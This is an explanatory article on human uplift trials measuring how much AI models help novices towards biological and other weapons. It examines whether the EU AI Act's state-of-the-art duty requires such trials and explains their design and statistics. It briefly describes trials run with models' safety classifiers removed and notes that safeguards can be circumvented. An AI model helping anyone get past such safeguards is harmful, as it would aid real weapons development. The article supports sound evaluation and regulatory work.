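# Human uplift trials for AI misuse risk: are they state of the art, and must developers run them?

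## What an uplift trial measures and what the law asks of developers

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with tasks relevant to misuse, such as the steps towards a biological weapon. The organisers give some participants the model and the others only ordinary tools, usually the internet, then compare the two groups' performance. The difference is called the uplift. AI developers, the research organisation RAND, government laboratories and a few independent groups have run a small number of these trials since 2024. Participants write plans or answer questions in some trials and do physical laboratory work in others.

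The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", and the European Commission has had the power to enforce that duty since August 2026. It is unclear whether this requires them to run uplift trials. The answer matters to developers because a trial with human participants takes far more time and money than an automated test.

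### Why a test score does not settle the matter

Most evaluations of AI models work like exams. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and counts the correct answers. Even if a model scored 90 per cent on a benchmark about laboratory virology, better than most trained virologists would, that wouldn't show that it could help anyone with access to it as well as a virologist could.

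But the evaluator tested the model alone. A novice with little or no training in biology who wants to grow a virus in a laboratory for the first time has to know what to ask. They also have to describe a cloudy flask well enough for the model to work out what went wrong, notice when an answer is among the ten per cent that are wrong, and do the laboratory work themselves. Even if the model scores highly on the test, the novice can get stuck at any of these points.

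The score can mislead in the other direction too. A set of separate questions will miss a good deal of what a model could do for a beginner over several weeks, like planning the work or looking at a photograph of a failed experiment. And even where the model plainly helps, the exam gives no clue whether a search engine and a textbook would have helped just as much. For judging risk this last point is probably the most important, since a person who means harm already has the search engine and the textbook. (A very low score is easier to interpret. A model that fails basic questions is unlikely to be much use to anyone.)

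A comparison group shows how much a model adds to what people can do without it. Suppose researchers randomly assign 50 novices to an AI arm, which has the model, and 50 to a control arm, which has only the internet. In the AI arm, 20 people (40 per cent) complete the task. That figure alone, like the exam score, is little evidence of how much the model helped. If 15 people in the control arm also succeed, the model has added ten percentage points to the success rate, and the risk ratio (the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's) is about 1.3. If only 2 people in the control arm succeed, the risk ratio is 10, and the model is far more worrying even though the AI arm's success rate is the same.

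Random assignment matters because people who choose to work with an AI model may be keener or better trained than people who don't, and that difference would look like uplift. The number of participants matters too, since with 50 people in each arm, luck alone could easily produce a gap between 20 successes and 15. The result also applies only to the kind of people who took part, the task they attempted, the time they had and their skill at using the model. A trial is therefore a more direct measurement than an exam score, but it still does not show exactly what a determined attacker could do.

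### Article 55 and the developers it binds

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires developers within its scope to evaluate their models under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The only method it names is adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave badly. Developers must document this testing. Article 55 does not mention human uplift trials.

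The terms "standardised" and "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a) can conflict, because a method at the front of the field may be too new to have an agreed standard protocol. A developer who wanted to avoid uplift trials could rely on "standardised", while a regulator who wanted them could rely on "state of the art". Article 55(1)(b) separately requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, without mentioning protocols or tools. Even if uplift trials fell outside point (a), a developer might need evidence from them to satisfy point (b).

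Article 55 binds "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Articles 51 and 52 contain the classification rules, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives their current text. A model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent. A developer whose model meets the high-impact condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no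 systemic risk.

The duty applies to only a few companies, but it is hard for them to escape. Article 55 has no exemption for open-source models, and developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before they put a model on the EU market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

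In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act. It drew attention mostly for postponing the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a different category that covers systems used in sensitive areas or built into regulated products. It left Article 55 unchanged but amended Article 56, on codes of practice, in a way that bears on how much weight the Code can carry.

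### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is a few lines long, and a developer could not tell from it what to do in practice. The Code of Practice is meant to supply that detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process involving many interested parties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A developer that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

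That certainty is limited, because under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, and recital 41 gives as a reason that codes of practice "have limited legal effect". In particular, they carry no presumption of conformity, which would require a regulator to start by assuming that a company has complied. Only a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, carries that presumption. A signatory that follows the Code fully is therefore in a good position, but the Commission could still find that the signatory's evaluations fell short of Article 55.

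The Code covers uplift trials in Measure 3.2, on model evaluations. Signatories commit to evaluations that suit the model and the risk and are at least state of the art, a term with its own definition in the Code. The measure gives examples of methods, which in the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase include structured questioning, task-based assessment, benchmarks, adversarial testing, "human enhancement studies", simulations and proxy evaluations for restricted material. "Human enhancement studies" here means human uplift studies, the name that CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses when it describes the same step and lists them alongside benchmarks and red teaming.

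Uplift trials are therefore one example among several, and a signatory does not breach the measure merely by choosing another method from the list. But the list illustrates a duty to use evaluations that are state of the art and appropriate to the risk. If an uplift trial turned out to be the only state-of-the-art way to find out whether a model helps novices towards a biological weapon, a developer that ran only benchmarks could hardly defend itself by pointing out that benchmarks are also on the list. On the other hand, the drafters knew about uplift trials and chose not to make them compulsory for biological risk, and a developer will certainly cite that choice in its defence.

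Under the Code, an uplift trial belongs to the full assessment, which includes the evaluations under Measure 3.2. Signatories carry out this assessment at least before placing a model on the market, and again when circumstances change materially. A trial would therefore fall in the weeks or months before a release, when the developer is most pressed for time. Signatories also carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, but automated tests are enough for these. They need not repeat earlier work that still fits the model, so a trial on one model might conceivably serve for a close successor.

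### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 was binding for a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents first among the large-scale harms that developers of systemic-risk models must address. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, can now demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrective measures. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog on data regulation, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

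The Office has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The article says the Office expects providers to have signed the voluntary Code by now or to comply with its three chapters in some other way, so in practice the Office already judges non-signatories by the Code.

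There is much less guidance on evaluation methods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, covers model evaluations that the European Commission carries out itself, not the tests that developers must run. It entitles the Commission to request the same depth of access that a developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, and to appoint independent experts. It also sets out the procedure for fines. The Commission could presumably use this access to have an outside group conduct an uplift trial, which would be one way to find out whether such a trial is feasible.

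A harmonised standard on model evaluation could eventually answer the question, and would take over the Code's role once published. Until then, developers keep considerable discretion. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complained in November that the Office is enforcing against definitions that still depend partly on the providers' own criteria. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, she argues, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Choosing to run benchmarks and skip an uplift trial looks like such a decision.

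Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to run an uplift trial or any other particular test. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, and to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to follow the Californian law closely, has similar requirements that apply from January 2027.

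European law is thus the only one of these that holds developers to a level of technical quality, but it does not name a method. This raises two questions. The first is where human uplift trials fall on the legal scale of technical maturity, and especially whether they have reached the state of the art that Article 55 requires. If they have, the second is whether the cost, delay and difficulty of a trial would excuse a developer from running one.

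## The three legal levels of technical maturity

German law distinguishes three levels of technical maturity that a statute can demand: the generally accepted rules of technology, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology (the "state of science" for short). The distinction goes back to a court case about a nuclear reactor. It offers a way to ask how mature a method, such as an uplift trial, must be before a law can require it. The Code of Practice also uses the phrase "state of the art", but with its own meaning.

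### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. Fast breeders are designed to produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the licence revoked and lost in the first court. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", but it did not list the precautions. The appeal court thought parliament owed the public more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

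The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act. The judges reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety, while open wording lets protection improve as knowledge grows. The drawback is that parliament leaves agencies and courts the difficult task of deciding case by case what the wording requires.

The judges compared three wordings that a legislature can choose from:

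- **Generally accepted rules of technology.** An agency or court only has to find out what the majority of practising technicians think. The drawback is that such a law lags behind new technology.
- **State of the art.** The method needs neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice. A court can't settle the matter by finding the majority view, so it has to assess the evidence for an advanced method itself. The judges acknowledged that this makes the facts harder to establish.
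- **State of science.** This is the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, and it obliges the authority to follow current research. The judges derived from it a principle of "the best possible protection against dangers and risks". The full German judgment draws a hard consequence: if the precautions that the latest research considers necessary cannot yet be built, the authority must refuse the licence.

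Even the state of science does not require zero risk. The authority may license a reactor although nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty, but the worse an accident's consequences would be, the less probable it must be.

The levels describe how demanding a statute is, so the same method can be compulsory under one law and optional under another. Imagine, for example, that two university groups have shown that a sensor can detect tiny cracks in a reactor vessel, but nobody manufactures it. An operator can ignore the sensor under a law that requires the generally accepted rules, and probably also under one that requires the state of the art in the German sense, because it is still a research device. Under a law that requires the state of science, the operator must have the sensor built or go without a licence if research shows that it is necessary for safety. If a manufacturer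 sells the sensor a few years later and a handful of plants use it, the state-of-the-art law covers it too. The law based on generally accepted rules still doesn't, because most engineers haven't adopted it yet.

Later German legislation clarified the middle level, the state of the art. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from a German commission on occupational safety in technical standards, quotes two workplace safety ordinances. Both tie the state of the art to how far advanced equipment and working methods have developed, and they direct employers in particular to comparable methods that have succeeded in practice. The University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit* likewise describes methods that companies have successfully tried in practice. On this account, the state of the art is a relative level of protection, which an employer finds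 by comparing existing solutions.

This seems to conflict with the Kalkar judgment, under which the state of the art needed no practical confirmation. The two are consistent if a few successful uses are enough, without the long record behind the generally accepted rules. Even so, a method that nobody has used outside research has a weak claim to be state of the art, the middle level in German law.

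A written standard also does not settle which level a method has reached. KAN cites a 1998 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that DIN standards, the country's national technical standards, may reflect accepted good practice or lag behind it.

### From legal labels to a scoring method

The Constitutional Court named the levels but did not say how to sort methods into them. The IT security industry needed a way to do this after July 2015, when Germany's IT Security Act required operators of critical infrastructure to protect their systems at the state of the art but did not define the term. The industry association TeleTrusT (2023) publishes a guideline for this purpose in cooperation with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The guideline defines the state of the art, in short, as the best-performing security measure on the market for achieving the law's aim.

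TeleTrusT rates each measure on two criteria, recognition by experts and proof in practice, and plots them on the two axes of a diagram. A new measure begins in the state of science and stays there until it comes onto the market, even if experts already think highly of it. It then enters the state of the art. As it spreads and standards bodies document it, it gradually passes into the generally accepted rules.

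TeleTrusT concedes that the line between the state of the art and the generally accepted rules is hard to draw. For technical measures, a new version of a product often marks the difference. For organisational measures, such as management processes, a written standard of the kind elsewhere called "best practice" often indicates general acceptance.

A measure can also lose its place on the scale if attackers have compromised it or its manufacturer no longer supports it. Experts then stop recognising it, and companies should stop using it, even if it is still on sale. This stage was added after TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018), an earlier German edition that listed only the steps from research to market to general acceptance.

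To place a measure on the diagram, assessors answer deliberately simple questions about each criterion. Every question has three possible answers, one for each legal level, and assessors must give reasons for their choice. No single question decides the outcome, because each covers only part of a criterion. Each answer is worth points, and the averages determine the measure's position. IT security experts evaluate each entry anonymously through an online platform. A panel then discusses the results and can reject the entry.

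Multi-factor authentication is an example. It requires users to prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a fingerprint. On proof in practice, the guideline notes that users can already activate it in many applications, so it is well past market entry. On recognition, the guideline lists regulators and standards bodies that call for it, including Germany's financial supervisor and the US standards institute NIST. But a username and password alone remain the most common way to log in, which may be why multi-factor authentication has not moved on to the generally accepted rules. UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a slide deck from an Austrian consultancy that contributed to the guideline, classifies it as state of the art. In a constructed example, the same slides classify post-quantum cryptography,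 which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, as not yet state of the art.

TeleTrusT issued a new edition of its guideline in June 2025, which Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) describes as completely revised. Most of the reported changes are to the catalogue of measures. *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, lists crisis management and defences against attacks on AI models among the additions. The method appears to be the same. *Marktkommentar #33*, a CyberCompare newsletter on the IT security market, reports that the guideline still classifies each measure by expert recognition and proof in practice, and still leaves each operator to judge whether it is proportionate.

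The guideline is not binding, but auditors and supervisory authorities often refer to it, and Clyde & Co expects courts to rely on it too. One reason for caution is that many of its contributors work for companies that sell security products or advice, which gives them an interest in what counts as state of the art.

TeleTrusT wrote the method for IT security, but its two criteria aren't specific to that field, and its definition covers services as well as goods. A test for AI models could therefore count as on the market once outside organisations offer to run it for a fee.

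### The Code's definition

The glossary of the Code's Safety and Security chapter defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

The lower limit of this definition matches the German middle level fairly well. TeleTrusT associates best practice with the generally accepted rules, and the Code places the state of the art above best practice. Under either definition, a developer can't defend its evaluations just by showing that most competitors do the same.

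TeleTrusT and the Code set different upper limits on the state of the art. TeleTrusT assigns a measure to the state of science until it reaches the market. The Code's definition of state of the art includes the forefront of research and mentions neither market entry nor proof in practice. Suppose three academic groups have developed a test for AI models and published good results, but no organisation offers it and no developer uses it. The test would belong to the state of science on the German scale, but it could already be state of the art under the Code.

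The Code's term therefore covers part of what German law calls the state of science, but probably not all of it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could fail to get a licence because it lacked a precaution that nobody knew how to build. The Code's duty, however, concerns evaluations that a developer carries out, and a developer can't carry out an evaluation that exists only as a proposal.

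| Legal standard | Must most practitioners accept the method? | Must it have a record in practice? | Does it cover a method that only researchers have used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules (German law) | Yes | Yes, an established one | No |
| State of the art (German law) | No | Disputed; TeleTrusT looks for market entry and successful testing | Normally not |
| State of the art (Code of Practice) | No | The definition sets no such condition | It can |
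| State of science (German law) | No | No | Yes |

The Code itself uses the phrase inconsistently. Its copyright chapter covers the technical signals rightsholders use to keep developers' software from collecting their works. The law firm Freshfields reports that the final text pairs "state-of-the-art" with the conditions that these protocols be "technically implementable" and "widely adopted" by rightsholders. Wide adoption is typical of the "generally accepted rules" level. This doesn't change what Measure 3.2 requires, because the glossary's definition belongs to the safety chapter, but it does make it harder to argue that the phrase has one natural meaning in this area of law.

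### Which meaning governs Article 55

The AI Act does not define "state of the art". The German version of Article 55 uses *Stand der Technik*, which is also the German name for the middle level of the Kalkar scale, but the shared term does not by itself make the German meaning apply. Unless an EU law refers to national law, the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the law's terms autonomously, so that they mean the same in every member state. It looks at the provision's wording, context and purpose. The Kalkar decision can help organise the argument, but it has no authority over the result.

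The Code's glossary doesn't bind the Court of Justice either, because the Code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55(2) reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, attributes one to the Code. Signatories have still committed to using the glossary's definition, but a developer that has not signed can argue that Article 55 requires less.

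Its best evidence would come from the Commission. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the definition that the Commission used when it asked the European standards bodies to write AI standards. That definition bases the state of the art on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" that are "accepted as good practice in technology". It does not necessarily include the latest research "still in an experimental stage". On the German scale this is the middle level at most, and the reference to accepted good practice brings it closer to the lower level, the generally accepted rules. The Code's definition suggests a higher level, because it places the state of the art beyond best practice.

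But the Commission's definition is weaker evidence than it looks. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised the draft version as vague "to the point of being circular", because it did not make clear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. Also, the Commission wrote the definition in 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, before the Act's rules on general-purpose models were final.

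EU product-safety law, from which the AI Act borrows much of its structure, gives the narrower reading firmer support. KAN cites the official guide to the Machinery Directive, under which a state-of-the-art solution uses the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost (the cost limit belongs with proportionality). Manufacturers need not adopt solutions "still at the development stage". This is close to TeleTrusT's market-entry test, but it comes from EU guidance, so the rule against importing national meanings does not exclude it. The word "standardised" in Article 55 also supports the narrower reading.

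The wording of the Act also supports the broader reading. Article 8, on high-risk AI systems, refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, but Article 55 omits those two words. The legislature could have repeated them if it had wanted to hold developers of the most capable models only to what the field generally acknowledges. Article 51, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act, also uses "state of the art" without the qualifier when it requires the Commission to update the thresholds for classifying models as technology develops. Article 51 offers only modest support, because it concerns how capable models are, while Article 55 concerns how to test them.

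The purpose of Article 55 is probably a better argument. According to the think tank interface, the Act is deliberately broad on this point so that new developments would not make it obsolete. Models change within months, so if the law could require a test only once it was generally accepted, developers might be evaluating each new model with methods built for much weaker ones.

The AI Office seems likely to favour the Code's meaning. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) treats Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the Code as spelling out the evaluations that Article 55 requires. Several of its authors work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The Office already judges non-signatories by the Code in practice, so a developer that prefers the Commission's 2023 definition will probably have to argue for it.

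Legal scholarship on the question is still thin. The first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's general-purpose model rules appeared only in April 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026). The most direct treatment, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues' *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), came out the same month. It points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art or who should settle competing claims.

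The memo proposes that scholars, civil society and independent experts establish the state of the art through scientific discussion, so that it is not decided by developers' practice alone. The AI Office would make the formal assessment, with support from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. A measure would have to be available, proportionate and open to independent scrutiny. "Available" here means technically feasible rather than aspirational. This is a lower bar than market entry, so some methods from the German "state of science" level would qualify, but ideas alone would not. The criteria are based on EU legal precedent, but the memo is a proposal that the AI Office is free to ignore.

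This middle position seems the most likely outcome if the question reaches the Court of Justice, which has not yet interpreted the phrase in Article 55. The article omits "generally acknowledged", so it is hard to equate the state of the art with accepted good practice, but it also says "standardised", which makes it hard to include every promising experiment. Under the middle position, a method that researchers have used successfully and described well enough for others to repeat would have a good claim to be state of the art, even if nobody sells it. A non-signatory could still make a respectable case for requiring market entry, but a signatory would find this harder because it has accepted a definition that begins with the forefront of research.

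## How an uplift trial is designed and analysed

Whether uplift trials count as state of the art depends partly on whether researchers have described them well enough for others to repeat. Most of the procedure comes from medicine, but AI adds complications. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in biosecurity and other fields about what tends to go wrong. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on medicine, economics and psychology to set out 33 guidelines. It says that the field still lacks common standards and that the guidelines need pilot testing before anyone designs a study around them.

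### Scenario, participants and tasks

The organisers start with a threat scenario, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want to make and which steps they must complete. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each scenario involved an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and participants had to plan every stage from obtaining materials onwards. A scenario has to be narrow to keep the trial manageable but, as one of Paskov's interviewees pointed out, finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on the routes that nobody studied.

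This is also the time to decide how much uplift would matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a twofold improvement as the threshold for its trials with experts, and that one of its models scored 1.97. If the company had picked the threshold after seeing that score, outsiders would have had little reason to trust the threshold.

Organisers can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit people with similar skills. Amazon set a minimum and maximum skill level for each field. Biology participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but not a degree in the subject. A 2025 laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in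 the main techniques. If participants know too much, the control arm succeeds without help and the model can add little. If they know too little, almost everyone fails in both arms. Even well-matched students may lack an attacker's motivation and patience, and practitioners disagree about which participants to use.

The tasks have to be harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones. In the Active Site trial, participants grew a common laboratory cell line, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a virus that doesn't cause disease. The organisers kept these tasks biologically separate so that their products could not be combined into something dangerous.

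A substitute task is useful only if success at it predicts success at the real task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose checking this by measuring how similar tasks are, then testing whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. They suggest that a substitute should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on those similar tasks, which is a modest requirement. Researchers must still judge whether results on the most dangerous task they can safely set carry over to the weapon itself.

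The way a task is set up can also hide uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a desk-based trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For one task, the organisers gave both arms a published paper describing the method they needed, and the AI arm did no better than the control arm. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the published paper had already given participants what they would have got from the model.

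### What each arm may use

The control arm can usually use the internet but not AI. This is hard to arrange because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and participants can open a chatbot at home. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written answers. Active Site supplied laptops and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. It also blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask friends for help. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted afterwards that they had occasionally used AI.

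When control participants secretly use AI, the two arms become more alike and the trial understates how much the model helps. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it, a risk ratio of 3. If one in five control participants secretly uses the model, the control arm's success rate rises to 14 per cent and the ratio falls to about 2.1. Tips passed between the arms have the same effect, which is a reason to keep the arms in separate rooms.

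A bonus for success makes participants try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. In the Scale AI trial, most participants on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing money.

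For the AI arm, the organisers must decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters called classifiers. If the model refuses, participants may fail at a task it could easily have helped them with. The trial therefore measures the safeguards as well as the model's ability, and its result stops being informative once somebody finds a way around them. Active Site used models without safety classifiers for this reason. Zhang and colleagues also tested some models without human users, and on one task they scored refusals as zero, the same as if the model had been incapable. A trial with safeguards on is still worth running to find out how well the released product resists misuse, but the report has to make clear which question the trial was meant to answer.

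The model may also change during the trial. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed a commercial model refusing more requests than before, although its name had stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed copy that the developer agrees not to update. Active Site chose realism instead and gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 on day 28 of the eight-week study. Its result therefore applies to access to a changing set of models in the summer of 2025, and less to any single model.

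### Training, randomisation and blinding

People who have never used a chatbot may benefit little from one, so organisers often train participants first. Active Site gave everyone four hours of instruction in using AI before assigning them to an arm. Training people before assignment gives both arms the same preparation, and nobody can drop out of the training because they dislike their assignment.

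A computer then assigns people at random. The staff who enrol participants should not know the next assignment, because they might steer a promising candidate towards one arm. In a small trial, chance can still put most of the experienced AI users in the same arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring people's skill with AI and their knowledge of the field beforehand, then randomising separately within each skill group.

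Some trials need fewer participants because they test the same person with and without the model. In Amazon's design, one group writes an attack plan without the model on the first day and revises it with the model on the second. Comparing each person's two plans controls for differences in talent, but part of any improvement could come from the extra time to think, since no group revises its plan without the model. Amazon's other comparison avoids this problem by using only first-day plans, some written without the model and others written with it by a separate group.

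Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have the model, because a chatbot has no equivalent of the placebo that keeps patients in a drug trial from knowing whether they got the medicine. Those with the model may work harder because they expect it to help, and those without it may give up sooner.

Trials can at least keep assessors from knowing which arm a result came from. In the Active Site trial, participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who played no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both arms before anyone tested them. It is harder to hide which arm a written plan came from. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, so an experienced grader could probably guess the source of many of them.

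Another weakness of grading written work is that experts disagree. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that graders practise together and that reports state how closely their scores agree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which a subject-matter expert scored each participant's final protocol. If only one person grades, readers can't tell how much the result depends on that person's judgement.

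### Registering the plan

Before collecting data, the organisers should deposit a dated plan with a registry. In it, they specify a single primary outcome, how they will measure it and which statistical test they will use. Without the plan, they could try many outcomes and report the one that looks best. If a model has no effect and the organisers test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent.

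Researchers can change a trial's plan after registering it, but readers can then see what changed. After its trial ended, Active Site lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because it had given participants too little DNA to reach the original target. No one analysing the results yet knew which arm each participant was in, so the change could not have been made to favour either result.

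Publishing the plan for a bioweapons trial could itself reveal dangerous information, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes run a confidential registry with independent reviewers. Organisers can also register forecasts. In an essay published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, one of the Active Site trial's co-authors recommends asking experts to predict the result in advance, because a finding that surprises them is more informative than one they all expected.

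### Risk ratios, confidence intervals and power

The main analysis should compare all participants by the arm they were assigned to, including those who dropped out. If discouraged participants leave one arm more often than the other, the people who remain in each arm are no longer similar groups. Active Site counted people who left early as not having completed the tasks.

The risk ratio (the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's) is easy to confuse with the odds ratio, which compares the two arms' ratios of successes to failures. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 but write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, so the risk ratio was roughly 3.5.

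The risk ratio has no finite value when nobody in the control arm succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new capability, but in a small trial it may be due to chance. If the true success rate is 6.6 per cent, a control arm of ten people has about an even chance of producing no successes.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true value. In the earlier example of two arms of 50 people, with 20 successes in the AI arm and 15 in the control arm, the risk ratio of 1.33 has an interval from about 0.8 to 2.3. These data are consistent with a model that slightly hinders people or one that more than doubles their success rate. If only 2 people in the control arm succeed, the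 ratio is 10 and the interval runs from about 2.5 to 41. The model then clearly helps, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Organisers choose the number of participants to reach the power they want. For comparing two success rates, the approximate number of people in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

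Here p₁ is the expected success rate in the control arm and p₂ the rate in the AI arm. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which looks for a difference in either direction and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power. The term in square brackets measures the random variation in the two arms. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the gap between their success rates, so halving the gap requires about four times as many people.

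In the Active Site trial, 6.6 per cent of the control arm completed the main laboratory sequence. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people per arm. Here p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.132, so the bracketed terms total 0.176, the squared gap is 0.00436, and n is 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436. Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, to 21.6 per cent, would take about 80 people per arm, because the bracketed terms total 0.231 and the squared gap is 0.0225.

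| Success rate in control arm | Success rate in AI arm | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 | 530 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | 80 | 130 |
| 6.6% | 33% | 30 | 50 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 | 65 |

Three rows of the table describe a doubling, and the required number falls from 2,300 to 40 as success becomes more common. For a doubling, the formula simplifies to 7.84 × (3/p₁ − 5), so when success is rare, halving the control rate roughly doubles the size of the trial. The reason is that rare success leaves very little to count. An arm of 80 people with a success rate of 6.6 per cent contains about five successes, and two lucky participants would raise that by 40 per cent. (With so few successes the formula itself is only a rough guide, and organisers would do better to simulate the trial.)

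Organisers have to guess the control rate before they start. Active Site expected 18.8 per cent of the control arm and 40.4 per cent of the AI arm to finish, so it needed about 75 people per arm for 90 per cent power in a one-sided test. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and at the control rate it observed, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

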